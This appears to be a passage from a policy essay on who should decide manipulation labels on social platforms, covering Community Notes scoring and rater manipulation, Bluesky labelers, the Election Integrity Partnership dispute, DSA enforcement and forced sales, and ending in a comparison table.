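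A platform can suspend accounts first and have an outside reviewer check them afterwards, so that only the announcement and the attribution have to wait. Platforms could otherwise object that outside review is too slow, since Appeals Centre Europe takes 65 days on average and a fake network can influence a campaign in its last week. For urgent announcements, the reviewer could have 48 hours, after which the company could publish and state that the review was unfinished. The data-centre announcement could have waited that long, since the posts that outsiders found were already seven months old.

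Secrecy is a more serious objection. Leaked detection signals would help manipulation operators, and a leaked allowlist might expose aid workers or dissidents, so the safeguards shouldn't involve publishing either. Fingerprints and zero-knowledge proofs don't disclose the underlying data, and an outside reviewer can work under the same confidentiality as an auditor. Each additional person with access makes a leak somewhat more likely, but the company could limit that risk by letting the reviewer examine files on its premises.

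The hardest objection to internal safeguards is that an owner can repeal any voluntary rule. On 28 October 2022, the day after buying Twitter, Musk announced a content moderation council and said the company would make no major content decisions and reinstate no accounts until the council met. Three weeks later he restored Trump's account after polling users, and the council never met. That December, Twitter also dissolved its Trust and Safety Council, an advisory group of around 100 outside organisations.

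Meta has made its commitment to the Oversight Board harder to withdraw. It funds the Board through a trust and can't take the money back. Under the Board's bylaws, Meta needs the consent of two-thirds of the members to remove a power it has granted. But it can stop adding money to the trust. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, Paolo Carozza, a Board co-chair, announced that Meta had funded the Board through 2028. Social Media Today noted that the renewal hadn't been certain. Zuckerberg, who controls Meta's votes, will effectively decide what happens after that.

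Under Article 71 of the DSA, a platform under investigation can offer commitments, and the Commission can make them legally binding. Breaking one can bring as large a fine as breaching the law itself, even if the Commission doesn't prove that any label was biased. X could commit to a recusal rule and to keeping a copy of its change log outside the company. These commitments would bind X only in the EU, but a log of changes to a worldwide classifier would be useful everywhere. The Commission has an obvious opportunity to ask for them in its open case on how X counters manipulation.

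## Putting the labelling in other hands

An owner can repeal almost any rule that a company adopts voluntarily, so some critics want someone outside the company to have the final say on labels. That could be the platform's users, competing label providers, independent researchers, other platforms or governments. All of them have tried some version of the job, and some have made serious mistakes.

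### Notes that users write and rate

Community Notes, X's system of user corrections, is the biggest of these experiments. Its supporters point out that no employee approves a note and no political camp can push one through alone. Until March 2022, a majority of raters decided. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) documents that the company then began to require agreement between people who usually disagree, and told both the public and the raters about the change.

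Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, explains the scoring. X's software predicts the rating a person will give a note by adding four numbers:

predicted rating = average rating + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

The positions lie on a single scale of opinion, which the software works out from past ratings. If raters at one end rate a note highly and raters at the other end don't, the last term accounts for the pattern and the helpfulness score stays low. X publishes a note if its helpfulness score reaches 0.40, its position is within 0.5 of the centre, and it passes some further checks.

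The software also pulls every score towards zero, as if each note began with about nine ratings of zero. If raters score a note 0.6 higher on average than their habits predict, its helpfulness after *k* ratings is 0.6 × *k*/(*k* + 8.97). Ten ratings bring it to 0.32, and it needs 18 to reach 0.40. A note rated 0.5 higher than predicted needs 36.

Requiring a minimum number of raters stops a few friends from getting a note published, but most notes never attract enough raters. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that had passed every test in the main scoring model except the one for helpfulness. A third of them had high enough average ratings but too few raters. X publishes about 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the post appeared. Meta publishes about 6% in its own version.

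The notes that do appear are mostly good. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by people who run the programme for X, cites two studies by outsiders. Allen and colleagues judged 97% of the notes they examined on COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate, and Slaughter and colleagues found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared.

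Coordinated raters can defeat the system, though. In simulations, *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) found that 5–20% of raters could suppress helpful notes of one political slant and leave the others largely alone. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, found what may be the first real case. During the 2024 British election, five accounts voted down 97% of the corrective notes on tweets they wanted to protect. Notes then disappeared unusually often from 84 tweets by Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and other Conservative accounts. Indicator couldn't tell who was behind the accounts, and some of their objections were correct. In the United States, The Federalist (2024), a conservative outlet, quoted one user of the Harris campaign's chat server who wanted volunteers to block notes "we don't like". The quote doesn't show whether anyone succeeded.

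Raters can see posts but not login data, so somebody else has to decide which raters are part of a coordinated campaign. That decision is also a manipulation label, and on X the owner still has the final say over it. Musk made this kind of accusation in February 2025, when he said governments and the media were gaming Community Notes. Columbia Journalism Review reports that notes had temporarily corrected some of his own posts shortly before.

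X also writes the scoring code. In 2024 it told outside programmers that it developed the code in a private repository and copied it to a public one with each update, and that it welcomed new scoring ideas outside the core algorithm. But X also published the notes and ratings every day, so outsiders can rerun the scoring. Few other decisions at X can be checked this way. Laprevotte reran the main model, as did *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026), which compared the rerun's results with the statuses X had assigned.

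Meta's version is harder to check. Meta plans to publish similar data, but it gave the Oversight Board only some headline figures, in confidence, for *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*. The Board advised Meta to keep notes out of countries with a history of large disinformation networks, because the method assumes that raters are independent and act in good faith. Meta said in its *Community Notes PAO* (2026) that it would implement the Board's recommendation on how to weigh these risks "in part".

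### When the company writes the notes

In 2024 X promised in its guide that it "doesn't write, rate or moderate notes" unless they break its rules. It no longer keeps the promise not to write them. X opened the programme to AI writers in September 2025, and Miller and colleagues report that the largest, the Community Writer, belongs to X's parent company. The Community Writer drafts notes with versions of Grok and produced 52% of those shown on X in June 2026. DiResta (2026), writing in *Briefing* with colleagues at Indicator, reports that its six accounts were writing 55% of them by September. They argue that X has taken back much of the power it had handed to users.

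Miller and colleagues answer that people still decide what appears. They say the AI writer uses the same public interface and has the same daily limits as anyone else's, and that anyone can read its code. It also adds to volunteers' work, since 42% of the posts that got a published note had no note proposed by a human. DiResta accepts that the raters remain a real filter but thinks X has advantages that outsiders can't match. X doesn't pay for Grok or for its own data, and it could afford to draft about 240,000 notes in June to get about 3,600 published. DiResta also runs a small AI note writer, so this criticism comes partly from a competitor.

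An owner can't make raters approve a note, but whoever controls the most productive note writer has a lot of influence over which posts get one. Suppose someone edited its instructions so that it skipped posts praising the owner's factory. Posts criticizing the factory would still get notes within the hour, but posts praising it would get them only if a volunteer or another AI wrote them. X publishes the instructions, so a reader could notice the edit if X runs the version it publishes.

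Notes fail most often on contested subjects. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) gives the example of a claim, which Musk helped to spread, that officials had rigged the count against Spencer Pratt in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement disputed it, and both people and AIs wrote notes, but none of the notes got enough agreement to appear. Meta's notes had their first nationwide American election this November. *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) concluded that they corrected politicians but often did something other than check facts.

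### Labels that users choose

Bluesky, a social network with about 41 million users, lets anybody run a *labeler*, a service that attaches labels to posts and accounts. Balduf et al. (2024) describe this as part of a design in which users choose between competing providers for most functions, including the feed and the server that stores their data. Advocates say this model leaves nobody with the final say, instead of giving it to someone else. People who disagree about whether forty accounts are fake can follow different labelers, and a labeler that slants its labels will lose subscribers. A government or a billionaire would have to capture every labeler to control what everyone sees.

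In practice Bluesky still does most of the moderation. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) reports that the company's own labelers apply to every user by default. Bluesky's *2025 Transparency Report Overview* counts 16.49 million labels applied and 2.45 million pieces of content removed. Bluesky also removed 3,619 accounts for suspected influence operations, mostly linked to Russia, according to Global Dating Insights, a trade site. These were about one in every 575 accounts it removed, and users who had chosen other labelers had no say in their removal.

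Bluesky also runs special labelers for Germany, India, Turkey, Russia and Brazil to comply with those countries' legal demands. Users there can't change these labelers' settings. The labelers for Germany, Turkey and Brazil have issued labels, so governments can evidently influence labelling even in a system that was meant to be decentralised.

In 2020 Francis Fukuyama and colleagues at Stanford proposed giving the job of labelling to independent companies, which they called *middleware*, and thought the law might have to force platforms to cooperate. On X, outside labellers could work only if the owner let them in. They could warn about manipulation networks that other companies have exposed, but they don't have the login evidence to find many on their own. People who have been fooled by accounts posing as neighbours may also prefer a labeller that doesn't flag those accounts.

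### A research body that receives every takedown

Another proposal leaves the decision with the platform but has it give the data on every takedown to an independent research body, which would publish its own view of who ran the network and whether anyone noticed it. The Stanford Internet Observatory did this for Twitter and others from 2019, and Twitter's October 2022 release was the last large example. DiResta describes the work as a check on exaggeration, because the most important finding was sometimes that an alarming network had spent months with no audience.

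Researchers can use the same skill to test claims that no platform has made. After strikes on data centres belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex, people online claimed that Russian bots had gone silent, and cited accounts supporting the AfD, Trump's MAGA movement and Reform UK. Graphika, a commercial research firm that tracks online networks, tested the claims in *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* and found no notable decline.

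The body would also need to see the investigations that the company closed without acting, so that it could notice favouritism. It would need money from several sources so that no single funder could shut it down.

Outside labellers can be badly wrong too. In August 2017 the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project of the German Marshall Fund in Washington, launched Hamilton 68, a public dashboard that tracked the topics discussed by about 600 Twitter accounts linked to Russian influence. The Alliance kept the list of accounts secret. For years, journalists used the dashboard to report that Russian bots were promoting various American hashtags.

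Yoel Roth, later Twitter's head of trust and safety, reconstructed the list from the company's records. He found 644 accounts, only 36 of them registered in Russia, and wrote in emails that they were "neither strongly Russian nor strongly bots". Many belonged to ordinary conservatives. Matt Taibbi published the emails in January 2023. The Alliance replied that it had always said the list included people who spread Russian themes without being controlled by Russia, and that reporters had ignored this caveat. The Alliance's own description did include the caveat, but nobody could test the dashboard without the list. Roth's colleagues at Twitter could test it, but they advised against confronting the Alliance in public.

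Governments have made similar errors. In May 2020 the State Department's Global Engagement Center, set up to counter foreign propaganda, said it had found a large network of accounts promoting Chinese messages. Twitter reviewed more than 5,000 accounts from the department's data and said many belonged to governments, charities and journalists. In this case the platform corrected the outside labeller, which is a reason to keep both platform and outside labelling.

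### The dispute over "censorship by proxy"

The fiercest argument about outside labellers concerns the Election Integrity Partnership. The Stanford Internet Observatory and the University of Washington set it up with Graphika and the Atlantic Council's research lab before the 2020 American election. Its analysts looked for false claims about voting, mostly made by Americans, and reported some of them to platforms.

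Critics, led by Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee, say the government used the partnership to do what the First Amendment forbids it to do directly. Their best evidence comes from documents. In July 2020 an Atlantic Council director wrote that his organisation had just set up the partnership "at the request of DHS/CISA", the cybersecurity agency in the Department of Homeland Security. The committee also published messages in which EIP analysts recommended that platforms remove particular posts. This August Sarah Rogers, the State Department's under secretary for public diplomacy, released documents that in Rogers's view showed the GEC was "heavily involved" in "censorship-by-proxy".

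DiResta, who helped to run the partnership and is a party to the dispute, says the documents show something much smaller. The GEC sent 15 tips relevant to the election work, of which 13 mentioned foreign state media. None included a request to remove content. The partnership chose nine to pass on, and the platforms ignored some of what it sent them. The EIP's 2021 report says the platforms took no action on 65% of the links it reported, labelled 21% and removed 13%. The Stanford team also denies that the agency commissioned the project and says the idea came from students who had worked there.

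The figures are fairly good evidence against the charge about the GEC. If a proxy ignores six of fifteen tips and platforms then ignore some of the rest, the government isn't controlling the outcome. The figures don't resolve the wider complaint, because the EIP itself recommended removals, was in regular contact with a federal agency, and dealt mostly with American speech. A platform might feel pressure to follow advice from such a body. Critics also point to the $100,000 the GEC gave to the Global Disinformation Index, a British group that in 2022 published a list of the ten riskiest American news sites, nearly all of them conservative or libertarian. The State Department said its money had paid for work abroad. The Federalist, one of the ten, sued.

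The Supreme Court did not settle the constitutional question in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). Two states and five social media users had accused federal officials of pressing platforms to suppress posts about COVID-19 and the election, and a district judge and an appeals court had largely agreed with them. The Court ruled 6–3 that the plaintiffs had no standing to seek an injunction. They hadn't shown that officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the restrictions they complained of or would cause new ones. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the platforms had independent reasons to moderate and often used their own judgement. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought that one of the plaintiffs had standing and that officials had coerced Facebook.

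The case decided neither whether officials had broken the law nor whether research groups had helped them, though both sides cite it as a victory. It does show how hard such claims are to prove. Someone who lost an account after a government tip would have to trace the decision back through the company and a research group to an official, using records that an ordinary user can't see.

Most of the institutions have since closed. Stanford wound down the Observatory's election work in 2024 after lawsuits and congressional subpoenas. Congress let the GEC's authority lapse that December, and the State Department closed its successor in April 2025. The FBI disbanded its task force on foreign influence in February 2025. DiResta notes that a State Department contractor was advertising this year for researchers who could map bot networks and coordinated campaigns, so the government evidently still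 wants the work done.

A future body could avoid much of this fight by analysing networks only after a platform had acted or closed the case, never recommending that anyone remove a post, and publishing every government tip when it arrived. These limits would make it slower and less useful during an election.

### Joint findings by several platforms

Platforms can also check each other. In August 2018 the security firm FireEye alerted Facebook to an Iranian operation, and Facebook, Twitter and Google each removed parts of it within days. Under a more formal arrangement, companies would publish a joint finding whenever two or more of them had separate evidence about the same operators.

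An owner couldn't bury a case that other companies had labelled. If Meta, TikTok and OpenAI named a network and X left it alone, X would have to explain why. The companies also hold login evidence, which users and academics don't. X's attitude to such cooperation is unclear. It had largely left the industry's information-sharing arrangements by early 2024. Yet according to Bernard (2025), in *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA*, X told EU regulators in its latest risk assessment that it works productively with governments to take down influence operations.

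Companies can share a blind spot, however. Meta, Google, OpenAI and X's parent all need data centres, so a joint panel of the four would be a poor judge of which critics of data centres are fake. Their errors also tend to have a common source, because one wrong tip can persuade all of them. Forty residents mislabelled by one platform can still campaign on the others, but they would disappear from all of them at once if the platforms shared a list and acted on it automatically.

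### Orders from governments and forced sales

Only a government can compel an owner who refuses to cooperate. Under the DSA the European Commission can order a platform to end an infringement and fine it up to 5% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it delays. A platform can also avoid a fine by making binding commitments, as Bernard notes TikTok did in December 2025. As a last resort the Commission can have the national regulator ask a court to block a service temporarily, but slanted labels would be very unlikely to justify this, because the infringement must cause serious harm and involve a crime that threatens people's lives or safety.

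Supporters of regulation argue that a regulator answers to courts and elected governments and can order a fair process without judging any account. But the regulator needs information first. *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), a report by the Civil Liberties Union for Europe and the European Partnership for Democracy, found that outsiders can't evaluate how well X's election measures work, because X discloses no metrics. It urges the Commission to use its power under Article 67 to demand information from a company.

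Brazil's ban on X shows that a state can force a platform to comply, and why people worry about giving it that power. In August 2024 Justice Alexandre de Moraes of the Supreme Court ordered X blocked nationwide because it had refused to suspend accounts he accused of spreading disinformation and had no legal representative in Brazil. Within six weeks X had named a representative, paid about $5 million in fines and blocked the accounts, and Moraes lifted the ban. But one judge had decided which speakers to silence, and millions of other Brazilians lost the service during the ban.

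Forcing an owner to sell goes further still, and the DSA doesn't provide for it. A 2024 US law required ByteDance to sell TikTok or leave the country, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in January 2025. Congress had feared that China would collect Americans' data and secretly manipulate the feed. The Court relied on the worry about data and didn't endorse a sale as a remedy for slanted content. The law covers only owners from countries it treats as foreign adversaries, so it couldn't be used against Musk or Zuckerberg.

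Antitrust law can break up companies, but not for bias. In November 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission lost its case to separate Instagram and WhatsApp from Meta. The TikTok sale also left a government with influence over the new owners, who owe their purchase to it. Bernard had already pointed out how exposed TikTok was while its American business depended on the administration choosing not to enforce the law.

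A milder remedy would be to end the extra votes after a fixed number of years. At one vote per share, Musk's stake of roughly 42% before SpaceX's listing would have given him by far the most votes of any shareholder, but not a majority. Other investors could have outvoted him, though they might care more about profit than about whether X treats two networks alike. Twitter protected the Pentagon's accounts while its ownership was widely spread.

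### The case for leaving it with the owner

Many people who distrust Musk or Zuckerberg would still rather they kept control of the labelling than see anyone else get it. A mistake by an official or shared body can spread to every platform, while an owner's mistake stays on one. People can sue or mock an owner and leave the platform, but a government-funded panel of experts may seem neutral and last for decades. Both Hamilton 68 and the GEC's list of accounts labelled real people as instruments of a foreign state, and "foreign" is a convenient word for anyone who wants to discredit an opponent. Politicians on both sides have used it, first about Russian bots and lately about opposition to data centres.

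A government labelling agency designed by one party will eventually pass to the other, and neither would want its opponents to run it. American law reflects some of this suspicion of government control by treating an owner's choices about a feed as protected speech.

The argument is persuasive against any outside body that can order removals. It is much weaker against one that can only publish, because a second opinion doesn't silence anybody, and an owner who disagrees can reply to an audience of millions. The argument also relies on rival platforms exposing each other's mistakes, which they can do only if outsiders can see what each platform has done.

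### Who can capture it, who can check it, and what if the owner refuses

| Who has the say | Who could capture it | Who can check it | If the owner refuses to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users, through notes | Coordinated raters, or the company that writes the code and half the notes | On X, anyone who reruns the published data. On Meta, so far only Meta | It ends, since the owner runs it |
| Labelers chosen by users | Each one's funders, or the provider of the default | Subscribers can compare labelers, but none has login evidence | It works only where the design or the law lets labelers in |
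| Independent research body | Funders, governments, or a company that selects the data | Other researchers, if it publishes its lists | It continues with public data and weaker attribution |
| Several platforms jointly | Companies with a shared interest | Each member, and outsiders if the members publish their evidence | The others can still publish what they found |
| Regulator | The government of the day | Courts, and the public if decisions are published | It can fine and sometimes block |
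| New owners after a forced sale | The buyers, and whoever approved them | Nobody new, unless the sale includes duties to disclose | It works, slowly, because refusal is the reason for the sale |
| The present owner | Already in one person's hands | Leakers, auditors and outside tests | Does not apply |

In the table, the arrangements that can force an unwilling owner to act depend on a government, which is also the body most likely to care which accounts get labelled. The arrangements that governments find hardest to capture can do little more than embarrass the owner. A regulator could avoid choosing labels itself if it only ordered the platform to hand over its takedown data and closed cases, and left others to interpret them. The owner could still withhold a case that nobody outside the company knew about. Other platforms' findings would be the best way to discover that a case was missing.
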